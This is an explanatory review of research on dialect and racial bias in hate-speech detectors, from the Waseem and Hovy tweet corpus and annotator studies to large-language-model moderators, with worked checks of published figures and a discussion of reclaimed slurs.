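Among tweets with the n-word, the detector trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus still flags black-aligned tweets as sexist about 1.5 times as often as white-aligned ones. The n-word is unlikely to be the reason, because it appears in so few of the training tweets. Other words in the same tweets are probably raising the score.

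The gendered slur, by contrast, is nearly enough by itself to get a tweet flagged, so the two groups are flagged at almost the same rate. The detector trained on the activists' labels flags only about a third of the tweets containing it. The activists had the same eleven criteria, so they may have applied the one about slurs less mechanically. But that detector also flags fewer tweets of every kind.

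For racism, the published rates in both keyword tests are about 1%, with no significant difference between the groups. These rates are probably too high. Each sample had 100 tweets, so one flagged tweet is 1%, and no published average is below 1%, even for classes that should be almost empty. Davidson and colleagues may have left out the samples in which the detector flagged nothing. If they did the same in the main test, the racism rates there are also too high. The sexism rates would barely change, because the detector flagged at least one tweet as sexist in nearly every sample.

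### How much of the gap comes from one slur?

Davidson and colleagues say word frequencies may explain part of the gap, but they do not calculate how much. Their published figures are enough for a rough estimate.

| | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets containing the gendered slur | 1.7% | 0.5% | |
| Share of those flagged as sexist | 96.3% | 94.4% | |
| Flags on tweets with the slur, as a share of all tweets | 1.64% | 0.47% | 1.17 points |
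| All sexism flags | 8.3% | 4.8% | 3.5 points |
| Flags on tweets without the slur, as a share of all tweets | 6.66% | 4.33% | 2.33 points |

Tweets containing the slur account for about a third of the gap (1.17 of 3.5 percentage points). Without them, the flag rates are 6.8% (6.66 / 98.3) and 4.35% (4.33 / 99.5), and the ratio falls from 1.72 to about 1.56.

The same calculation for the n-word gives another 0.32 points, though some tweets contain both words and would count twice. Together, the two keywords explain at most about 42% of the gap. The share for the gendered slur could be higher if Davidson and colleagues searched only for the exact spelling, because that search would have missed the plural. Their program strips word endings, so the detector would treat the plural in much the same way as the singular.

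The rest is unexplained. Ordinary words linked to the sexism label, such as "girl" or "women", may be more common in the black-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues suspect that harmless features of AAE also contribute, but they did not examine which features raised the scores.

### The racism result with BERT

Mozafari and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with a BERT detector trained on Waseem's two merged sets. They ran it on 10,000 tweets from each group, chosen by Davidson and colleagues' rule. They later reweighted the training data to reduce the gaps, but the figures here predate that correction.

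Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had already tested a smaller neural network trained on the original corpus alone. They selected individual tweets rather than users, choosing those that Blodgett and colleagues' model scored above 0.80. The table compares the three tests. Sap and colleagues don't print racism figures, so the table shows what remains after subtracting the other two classes.

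| Detector | Sexism: black-aligned | Sexism: white-aligned | Racism: black-aligned | Racism: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, logistic regression | 8.3% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Sap and colleagues, neural network | 17.5% | 8.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Mozafari and colleagues, BERT | 16.2% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

All three tests find a gap in the same direction for sexism, and the gap is larger with the neural networks. They disagree on racism. Mozafari and colleagues report that their detector was about ten times as likely to assign black-aligned tweets to the racism class, and they attribute this to the model rather than the dataset.

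One difference is that Davidson and colleagues counted flags, while the other two groups averaged probabilities. A tweet given a 30% probability of being racist counts as 0.3 in such an average, even though the detector might well label it "neither". An average of 4.9% could therefore come from many flagged tweets or from almost none. But Sap and colleagues also averaged probabilities and found no real gap for racism, so the averaging can't be the whole explanation.

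The merged training data are another difference, though probably a minor one. By Mozafari and colleagues' percentages, the merged set has about 2,110 racist tweets, only around 140 more than the original corpus. Davidson and colleagues trained detectors on each of the two sets separately, and those detectors flagged hardly any black-aligned tweets as racist.

BERT itself may be the main cause. Unlike logistic regression, it treats words that occur in similar contexts as related, so it might connect words about Black people with hostile tweets about Muslims. This is a guess, since Mozafari and colleagues do not show which tweets received high racism scores.

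The paper's figures may also contain a mistake. The t statistic compares the gap between two groups' averages with the variation inside each group. For two sets of 10,000 probabilities that average 4.9% and 0.5%, it must be at least about 19, but the paper gives 10.45. Either the samples were smaller than stated or one of the numbers is wrong.

To settle the question, researchers could train logistic regression and BERT on both the original and the merged corpus, and run all four detectors on the same tweets. They would need to publish the flags as well as the average probabilities. Reading a few hundred of the tweets with the highest racism scores would also help explain the gap, for example by showing whether most of them contain the n-word or are ordinary remarks in AAE.

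### Vocabulary or grammar?

Either the vocabulary or the grammar of AAE could raise a detector's score. Harris, Halevy and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022). They trained BERT detectors on the 2017 Davidson dataset and on Founta and colleagues' tweets, but not on the Waseem and Hovy corpus. They then ran the detectors on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' model scored at 0.9 or more for AAE.

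To test the effect of vocabulary, they replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of these tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

| Detector's class | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson 2017, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Replacing the swear words made a large difference, but the detectors still flagged more than half of the edited tweets. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 edited tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and broadly confirmed the effect, but found that its size depended heavily on the replacement words.

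To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues searched for phrases such as "they was", "he be" and "ain't nobody". The detector trained on the 2017 Davidson data classified 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets as offensive. For each of three kinds of grammatical feature, the rate among tweets containing it was between 27.9% and 28.7%. A fourth kind occurred in only 138 tweets. Harris and colleagues conclude that the features they examined have little effect.

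This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the tweets already had high scores for AAE. The test shows that AAE tweets with these phrases are flagged no more often than other AAE tweets. It can't show whether AAE grammar contributes to the gap between AAE and standard English, since it included no white-aligned tweets. The phrase list also includes "gonna" and "wanna", which are common in most informal English, and some phrases that contain slurs.

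Other research suggests that swear words don't fully explain why detectors flag AAE more often. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested six existing tools on tweets, YouTube data and interview transcripts, and found that heavy use of AAE expressions still raised toxicity scores after controls for grammar, types of word and meaning. The subject of a tweet may matter too. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that most topics in Founta and colleagues' data had no link to AAE, but that one of two topics especially common in abusive tweets had a strong link.

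For the Waseem and Hovy corpus, vocabulary is a more likely explanation than grammar. Davidson and colleagues' detector could pick up grammar only through short phrases such as "he be", which get little weight unless they occur often in the training tweets. But nobody has run Harris and colleagues' test on a detector trained on this corpus.

### Are the extra flags mistakes?

The gap in flag rates could reflect real differences as well as false alarms. Davidson and colleagues see no reason to expect a difference in sexism between the groups. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than another, and add that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. Both are reasonable starting points, but neither team tested them.

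Whether a flag is a mistake also depends on the definition of sexism. Waseem and Hovy's first criterion covers any tweet that contains a sexist slur. The gendered slur accounts for a third of the gap, and under that rule most of the flags in that third are correct, even when friends are using the word casually. Someone who thinks casual use is harmless would count many of them as errors, but would object to the rule more than to the detector.

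Many of the flags in both groups are probably wrong. Davidson and colleagues note that high flag rates may signal too many false positives, and the share of tweets flagged as sexist in each group is above 3%, the top of Founta and colleagues' estimate of how many tweets are abusive. Working out how the errors are divided between the groups requires assumptions about how common sexism is in each.

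Sap and colleagues measured false positives on test tweets from the corpus itself. Their detector wrongly classified 2.8% of AAE tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets as sexist. For racism, the rates were 0.9% and 3.2%, so it wrongly flagged white-aligned tweets more often. These results count against the idea that the detector makes more mistakes on AAE, but only if the corpus's labels are right. If the annotators mislabeled AAE tweets, a detector that repeated their mistakes would be scored as correct. Sap and colleagues urge caution because the test tweets came largely from the same few accounts as the training tweets.

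The dialect model and the detector may also rely on the same words. Blodgett and colleagues list "bxtch", a respelling of the gendered slur, among the words most strongly tied to the Black-associated vocabulary. Users who often write such words are more likely to pass the 0.80 cut-off, so the black-aligned group may contain more of these words than Black people's tweets do in general. Davidson and colleagues concede that this could amplify the gaps. They partly address the problem with keyword tests, which still show a gap among tweets that all contain the same word. They accept that the tests control for only one word at a time and that they cannot rule out real differences between the groups.

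Grouping tweets by the author's race instead of by wording avoids this circularity. Sap and colleagues had tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, including 374 African American and 3,184 white participants. The average probability of sexism was 10.0% for the African American participants' tweets and 8.4% for the white participants'. The gap is in the same direction as before but is 1.6 percentage points instead of 9.3.

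The smaller gap may partly mean that the dialect model exaggerates the problem. But much of the shrinkage could come from African Americans who rarely tweet in AAE, since the model's score correlated at only 0.21 with self-reported African American race. In that case, people who write mostly in AAE could still face a large gap that does not show in the average.

Huang and colleagues used software to guess tweet authors' race from their profile photos. In their combined dataset, false positive rates for white and non-white authors differed by roughly 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the detector. Huang and colleagues do not say which group had the higher rate. They also report that the n-word and a gendered slur were more typical of white authors, the opposite of what Davidson and colleagues found.

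That contradiction is less serious than it seems, because the non-white group combines Black, Asian and Latino authors and so provides little evidence about AAE. The words most typical of the group include "feminism" and "freebsd" (an operating system), which suggests that a few prolific accounts may have shaped the word list.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that a proper test needs tweets with reliable information about both the author's race and whether the tweet is abusive. Three years later, Harris and colleagues wrote that such a dataset was still missing.

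## How much of the dialect gap comes from the people who label?

Nobody has measured how much of the gap in the Waseem and Hovy corpus comes from its annotators. Experiments that tested annotators directly used other tweets, so they show how annotators could have contributed to the gap in this corpus, but not how much they did. In 42.5% of ratings in the main experiment, annotators judged that a tweet in African American English (AAE) could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when annotators also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they saw its author's likely race.

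Labelling is one of three possible causes of the gap. The search used to collect tweets can bring in abusive African American English (AAE) but little harmless AAE. Annotators can mislabel harmless tweets because they don't know the dialect, and this is the only one of the three problems that new labels would fix. A detector can exaggerate whatever link between dialect and label it finds in its training data.

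### Dialect and labels in three datasets

In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap and colleagues tested both sentences on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity detector. It gave the AAE version a toxicity score of 95% and the other version 6%. An annotator who doesn't know the idiom could also mistakenly label the AAE version toxic.

To look for signs of this in existing labels, they scored tweets with Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model and calculated the correlation between the AAE score and each label. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

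| Dataset | Label | Correlation with AAE score |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 0.420 |
| | Hate speech | −0.057 |
| Founta | Abusive | 0.355 |
| | Hateful | 0.141 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 0.168 |
| | Racism | −0.117 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The AAE score shares about 18% of its variation with the "offensive" label in the 2017 Davidson dataset, but only 3% with the sexism label in the Waseem and Hovy corpus.

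Single words explain little of the correlation between dialect and labels in the two larger datasets. Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations, each time leaving out tweets that contained a particular word, and almost all held up. The exception was Founta and colleagues' "hateful" label, whose correlation fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without tweets containing "n*gga" or its plural.

These correlations don't show how much of the gap comes from the way tweets were collected and how much from the way annotators judged them. If researchers find AAE tweets mostly by searching for slurs, AAE will correlate with the "offensive" label even if annotators judge every tweet correctly. Davidson and colleagues think this happened in the 2017 dataset. Its search list had thousands of terms, but some that are common in AAE appeared on Twitter more often than the rest, so the dataset overrepresents AAE.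 For Founta and colleagues' dataset, they worry about the labelling instead, because 48% of the crowdworkers were in Venezuela and may not have known English well enough for the task.

In the Waseem and Hovy corpus, two accounts posted over 70% of the sexist tweets, so the correlation of 0.168 may mostly reflect the writing style of those two accounts. Recalculating the correlation without their tweets would be a simple check, but there seems to be no published result.

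### What the detector adds

Sap and colleagues also trained a neural network on each of the two larger datasets and compared its false positive rates for AAE and white-aligned tweets.

| Training data | Class | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

A detector that reproduced its annotators' labels perfectly, including their mistakes, would have no false positives in either group. The gaps in the table therefore come from errors that the detectors add to whatever bias the labels already have.

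The 46.3% false-positive rate applies to a small group of tweets. The detector classified 94.3% of the AAE test tweets correctly, so it got 5.7% wrong. Those errors include the 46.3% of tweets without an "offensive" label that it wrongly called offensive, so tweets without that label can be at most 5.7 / 46.3, or 12%, of the AAE test tweets. Annotators had therefore labelled at least 88% of the AAE test tweets offensive, compared with 77% of the whole dataset. A detector trained on so little harmless AAE will tend to flag it, even if every label is right.

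The detector trained on Founta and colleagues' data also made the opposite error with white-aligned tweets. Of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, it classified 30.5% as normal, compared with 4.2% of the AAE tweets with those labels.

Both detectors gave AAE tweets from outside their training data about twice the average probability of being offensive or abusive (38.7% versus 18.5% for one detector, and 24.6% versus 11.4% for the other). The ratio fell to about 1.5 when tweets were grouped by their writers' stated race.

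The detector trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus had almost the same false positive rate for sexism in both dialects when Sap and colleagues tested it on the corpus's own tweets. That test showed no sign that the detector added to the bias in the labels, although a gap between the dialects appeared on tweets from elsewhere.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues ran the experiment on annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They took 1,351 tweets from the two larger datasets, covering different dialects and labels, and collected five ratings of each tweet in each of three conditions. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw its likely dialect, and 81 saw the tweet with its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. About three quarters of the workers were white.

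The workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows their ratings of the AAE tweets.

| | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to me: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offensive to me: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |

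If "yes" counts as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both groups. For "offensive to me", the only statistically significant fall was from 0.33 to 0.25, among workers who saw the likely race.

The label on an AAE tweet can depend on what its annotators know about the dialect or the author. But the annotators in the experiment also received instructions saying that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with "n*gga" and the suffix "-ass" as examples. The race instructions also included an example in which a Black author's tweet with "my black ass" was marked as not toxic. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the information and the guidance on how to use it.

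Workers also had a financial reason to follow the hint, because the instructions warned that people whose answers were very different from what the researchers wanted might get less work in future. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers and found that most put the instructions ahead of their own views, because they might not get paid otherwise. One said of definitions of hate speech that "you follow the rules" even when you disagree. Sap and colleagues suggest that workers may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

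The results also leave out the ratings of white-aligned tweets. If the reminder made workers more lenient towards those tweets too, some of the effect is not specific to AAE. Without those ratings, we can't calculate what share of the dialect gap the reminder closed.

Annotators of the Waseem and Hovy corpus could also have misread AAE tweets. None of the corpus's eleven criteria mentions dialect, so they had no instruction that might have prompted them to reconsider a label.

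### Do annotators' beliefs explain it?

Prejudice could also make annotators judge AAE harshly. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swear words. The scale of racist beliefs used statements such as "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States."

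| Correlation with | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | AAE posts: offensive | AAE posts: racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | not significant | 0.09 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | not significant | 0.08 (borderline) |

The paper's abstract mentions both patterns in one sentence, but one is much stronger than the other. Annotators' scores on the racist beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation in how racist they found the AAE posts. Annotators' beliefs are a serious problem for recognising racism, but in this study they explain almost none of the differences in how annotators rated AAE.

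In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Raters' scores on the racist beliefs scale had only a borderline link with how offensive they found these posts and no significant link with how racist they found them. The AAE posts could contain swear words, which conservatives had also rated as more offensive in the first study, so part of the political difference may be about swearing. The link with politics was stronger for AAE posts containing "n*gga", which conservatives rated as more racist.

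In the first study, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, although Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to be harsher. This counts against the idea that Black annotators would automatically label AAE more leniently, but the result comes from only five posts, none containing swear words.

Waseem's labelers were feminist and anti-racist activists, so racist beliefs are an even less likely explanation for their labels. A detector trained on those labels still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. The choice of tweets, or the labelers' unfamiliarity with AAE, seems a better explanation for this gap.

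Labellers' beliefs about women may matter more for a corpus with so many sexism labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 workers label tweets sent to seven public figures and compared their labels with those of experts. In the first round, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts on 70.3% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 62.6% and centrists on 57.5%. Workers with more "benevolent" sexism, a protective but condescending attitude to women, agreed with the experts less and labelled more tweets as hate speech. Men and women did not differ significantly in accuracy.

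These accuracy figures partly measure how readily people flag tweets. The experts considered 90 of the 140 tweets harmless, so a worker who flagged nothing would have agreed with them on about 64%. In the first round, right-leaning workers flagged 41.5% of tweets and left-leaning workers flagged 28.9%. This makes it hard to predict which way annotators' attitudes would bias a corpus, since a sexist annotator might flag too much rather than too little.

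Stereotypes about the target group also have a small effect on labels. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) had 857 Americans rate the warmth and competence of eight groups, including women, Muslims and African Americans, and then judge 56 posts from the social network Gab that mentioned these groups. Participants gave 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point they gave its competence on an eight-point scale. Warmth ratings made no significant difference.

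Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a BERT detector on 27,665 Gab posts labelled by trained annotators. It made more false alarms and missed more hate speech in posts about groups whose names are less associated with warmth and competence in word vectors built from Wikipedia. This analysis didn't measure the annotators' own stereotypes, so it doesn't show that those stereotypes caused the errors. It also concerns the groups a post mentions, whereas the dialect gap concerns how a post is written.

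### Race and gender together

If annotators associate Black men with aggression, they might judge the same wording more harshly when it sounds like a Black man's. Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) looked for this bias in Founta and colleagues' labels in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*. Tweets with African American language features were up to 3.7 times as likely as others to be labeled "abusive", and gender made little difference. Tweets that seemed to come from African American men were up to 77% more likely than others to be labeled "hateful". Those that seemed to come from African American women were only slightly more likely than white authors' tweets to be labeled "hateful".

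Kim and colleagues calculated these figures using logistic regression, so they may be ratios of odds rather than of probabilities. If 20% of white-aligned tweets were abusive, for example, odds 3.7 times as high would correspond to a probability of 48%, which is 2.4 times as high.

A bigger problem is that Kim and colleagues inferred both race and gender from the text. They used Blodgett and colleagues' model for race and trained their own for gender, which was right only about 70% of the time. They warn that the 77% could be sensitive to such errors and should not be taken at face value. Annotators may also have been reacting to particular words. The link between AAE and the "hateful" label in this dataset depends largely on "n*gga", so if the gender model associated that word with men, the tweets it attributed to Black men would have more "hateful" labels regardless of what annotators thought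 of Black men.

### How stable are the effects of identity?

An annotator's identity matters in some studies and not in others. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (*Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, 2020) trained separate detectors on labels that different groups had given to the same Wikipedia comments. Detectors trained on men's and women's labels performed about equally well (p = 0.83), but performance differed significantly when annotators were grouped by first language, age or education.

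The language result is relevant because only one of Waseem's 16 activists was a native English speaker. Detectors trained on non-native speakers' labels of Wikipedia comments found fewer personal attacks than those trained on native speakers' labels, but raised about as many false alarms. Non-native annotators could explain the dialect gap only if they saw abuse where there was none. Wikipedia comments may be a poor test of that, since people are less likely to write them in AAE than tweets.

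Two studies from 2026 also reach different conclusions. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines labels that divide annotators into opposing camps. It links these divisions to ethnicity in every dataset but one, especially among African American annotators, and consistently to gender, while the effect of age varies. *Who and What?* (2026) tests which annotator characteristics still predict toxicity ratings when the data are split in different ways. Only two non-demographic characteristics predicted them in all three splits: how comfortable the annotator was seeing the post and whether they thought it should be removed. No demographic trait did.

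That second result is less informative than it sounds, because someone who wants a post removed will usually call it toxic too. But it suggests that an annotator's race or gender is a poor substitute for asking what they think of a particular post. The two studies are compatible, since a group can disagree with others about some posts without differing much on average.

Researchers often can't test how much annotators' backgrounds contribute to the dialect gap. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of the hate-speech datasets they surveyed, more than half, do not report annotators' demographics. *ModelCitizens* (2025) lets researchers directly compare labels from members of the group a post is about with labels from other people. It has about 40,000 labels from 828 annotators for posts about eight groups, half of them from group members.

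### Correction or double standard?

Suppose annotators call an AAE tweet offensive, then change their minds when they learn its dialect. The change could be seen as correcting a mistake, because they now understand what the tweet means, or as applying a double standard, because they would still call the same words offensive from somebody else.

Which view is more convincing depends on what the annotators were told. Explaining that "his ass" can mean "him" is like translating the sentence, and the new label would apply to anyone who uses the idiom. Telling annotators that the author is Black makes the label depend on who wrote the tweet. A detector that sees only the text can't reproduce that label without guessing the author's race, and it will sometimes guess wrong. A lenient rule for AAE could also leave Black women unprotected from sexist abuse written in AAE.

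The priming experiment can't settle this, because its dialect instructions also encouraged workers to treat dialect as a sign of race. A better test would give one group only a translation of unfamiliar expressions and another only the tweet author's race.

The hardest cases are reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. In the 2017 Davidson dataset, many crowdworkers labelled tweets containing "n*gga" as offensive, a label meant for language that is rude but not hateful. Waseem and two co-authors objected in 2018 that it is problematic ever to consider the word offensive, because speakers of African American English use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues agreed that nobody should penalise African Americans for using it, but replied that this left open what to do when other people use it, such as a white user talking about a Black user.

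Their own figures show that this is a practical problem. The word is much rarer in white-aligned tweets, but there are so many more of these that they account for nearly half of its uses in the data, roughly 22,000 tweets compared with 25,000 black-aligned ones. Some of the people who wrote them may be Black, and many of the uses may be friendly, but a rule that the word is never offensive would also let through any that are hostile, while always treating it as offensive would wrongly flag a great many ordinary conversations in AAE.

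Asking members of the group doesn't produce a clear rule either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators each judge 100 texts containing a slur against their own group. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each text, first supposing that its author belonged to the group and then supposing otherwise. Agreement was low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.17 for the n-word when annotators imagined a Black author and −0.06 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black. Only six to nine people judged each slur, and the researchers recruited them through AI research networks, so the results may not represent the wider communities.

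Chance and colleagues also compared these judgements with Perspective's scores. For the n-word, the scores were much closer to the judgements annotators made when they imagined that the author was not Black. The average difference between the score and the share of annotators who would report the text was 0.14 in that case and 0.42 for an imagined Black author.

The Waseem and Hovy corpus contains very few tweets with the n-word, so the same dispute mainly affects its sexism labels. The first labeling criterion makes no exception for friendly uses of a sexist slur. In Chance and colleagues' study, agreement among women about the gendered slur was also low, with scores of 0.20 for an imagined female author and 0.25 for any other author.

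## Do detectors built on large language models show the same pattern?

Large language models also tend to rate African American English as more toxic than standard English with the same meaning. In early 2026, 18 of 19 models did so in a test with matched messages. Many moderation systems also treat reclaimed slurs as hateful. But few of these tests measure hate-speech detection directly, and the newest general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already have successors.

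### A written policy instead of labelled tweets

Developers train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, then tune it to follow instructions. A platform can use the model to detect hate speech without anyone labeling tweets first. It gives the model a written policy and a post, and asks whether the post violates the policy.

ShieldGemma, a Google language model tuned for moderation, turns the answer into a flag by comparing the scores that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

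p(violation) = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_yes − z_no))

This is the logistic regression formula again, with the difference between two scores in place of z. If "Yes" scores 2.0 and "No" scores 1.4, the probability of "Yes" is 0.65, and a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 flags the post. Each run of characters added a fixed amount to the score in Waseem and Hovy's detector, but a language model's scores depend on the whole input, including the policy. Editing one sentence of the policy can therefore change the result for the same post.

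A detector like this can be biased even if it wasn't trained on the 2016 labels, possibly because of its pretraining text. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite findings by Deas and colleagues that AAE makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets, and that automatic quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately. A toxicity filter is itself a detector, so bias in an older filter can affect a language model that was not trained on the same labels.

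Human preferences are another possible source of bias. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores to tune the language model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matching texts in AAE and mainstream English. The models were 4% less accurate on the AAE texts and often gave them lower scores. Bias could get into a detector this way, but the paper did not test hate-speech detection.

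The wording of the policy matters too. ShieldGemma's policy on hate speech names racial slurs, which may lead it to flag friendly uses of them. The policy for Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur does neither, so flagging one would misapply the policy.

Language models can also pass their biases on to ordinary detectors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained small detectors to find hate speech on TikTok, using labels from either people or language models. Three of the four detectors scored higher when trained on 24,774 labels from a GPT model than on 3,800 human labels, and the GPT labels cost a tenth as much. The lower cost makes this method attractive, but a detector trained this way may learn any dialect bias in the language model's labels.

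### The same message in two dialects

In May and June 2024, Malik, Ng and colleagues tested hate-speech classification directly by having four models, now old, label 3,000 sentences from sites such as Twitter and Reddit as hateful or not hateful (*Who Speaks Matters*, 2024). They repeated the test after adding the speaker's ethnicity ("The African-American person said …"), and again after Llama-3-8B had rewritten the sentences in a dialect. The table shows how often the classification changed.

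| Model | Stated African American | Stated British | AAE rewriting | British rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

The larger or newer model in each pair changed its classification less often. In three of the four models, rewriting sentences in AAE changed slightly fewer classifications than rewriting them in British English, so AAE in particular can't explain most of the changes. But these totals combine changes from "hateful" to "not hateful" with changes the other way. Malik and colleagues report that sentences first classified as "not hateful" were more likely to become "hateful" when rewritten in AAE or Jamaican English than in the other dialects. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-turbo mostly kept their "not hateful"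 classifications.

The rewritten sentences are a weak point of the study. Llama-3-8B turned a harmless sentence about a procedure into a caricature that included "Ah ain't got time fo' no mess", which adds irritation as well as dialect. In 372 of the 15,000 rewritings, it produced a refusal instead of a rewritten sentence. If the original was hateful, a detector that correctly labeled the refusal as not hateful would count as having changed its classification.

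Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, controlled the wording more closely. The test used 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration, each in standard English and in an AAE version made with documented features such as habitual "be" and "ain't". Between January and March 2026, Törnberg ran them through 19 models:

- GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5
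- Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4
- Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite
- Grok-3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4.5-Air and Mistral Large

On average, the models labeled the AAE versions toxic 9.1 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 had a gap in that direction. All 19 detected anger more often in the AAE versions, by 15.3 points on average, and the gap was statistically significant for nine of them.

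This is the best evidence that the dialect problem didn't end with the older detectors, because the two versions have the same content and the models come from nine organisations. But it doesn't give a false positive rate, since the messages aren't labelled as harmless or harmful. The models also answered a question about toxicity instead of applying a hate-speech policy. And 20 confrontational messages are a small sample, so the 9.1 points can't be compared with the 3.5-point gap that Davidson and colleagues found on ordinary tweets.

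A detector's overall accuracy can hide such a gap. Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with human labels on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal it. If only a few of the sampled posts are in AAE, extra errors on those posts will barely change the overall accuracy.

### Emotion, sentiment and refusals

Research on emotion recognition, a related task, helps to explain what the models react to. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 and older systems on 875 tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. Models based on GPT and BERT wrongly found anger in tweets written in African American English (AAE) more than twice as often as in other tweets. The false positive rate of SpanEmo, a popular BERT-based model, was 60% for AAE tweets and 25% for the others.

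Three African American speakers of AAE labelled the tweets with many AAE features, while the whole group of annotators labelled the others. Comparing error rates based on different groups' labels can mislead, but here it probably makes the gap look too small. The AAE speakers generally reported more emotion than the other annotators, so there were fewer tweets in which a model could wrongly find anger. Dorn and colleagues also found that swearing and similar features of AAE influenced the models, and the annotators who did not speak AAE, more than they influenced the AAE speakers.

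Grammar may matter more in other tasks. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) covers six open models: Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Phi-3-Medium-14B, Phi-4-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. All six tended to prefer standard English continuations, even after a passage in AAE, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" produced the strongest preference. The models also gave different sentiment labels to the AAE and standard versions of the same tweet in 15% to 53% of pairs. These percentages show that the labels were inconsistent, but not that the AAE version got the more negative one.

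Haq and Saldías found the opposite pattern. They had Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics, and collected more than 24,000 responses. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. They almost never refused when the instruction was in AAE and the user's race was not stated. Haq and Saldías think safety training makes the models respond to explicit words for groups but not to the cues in a dialect.

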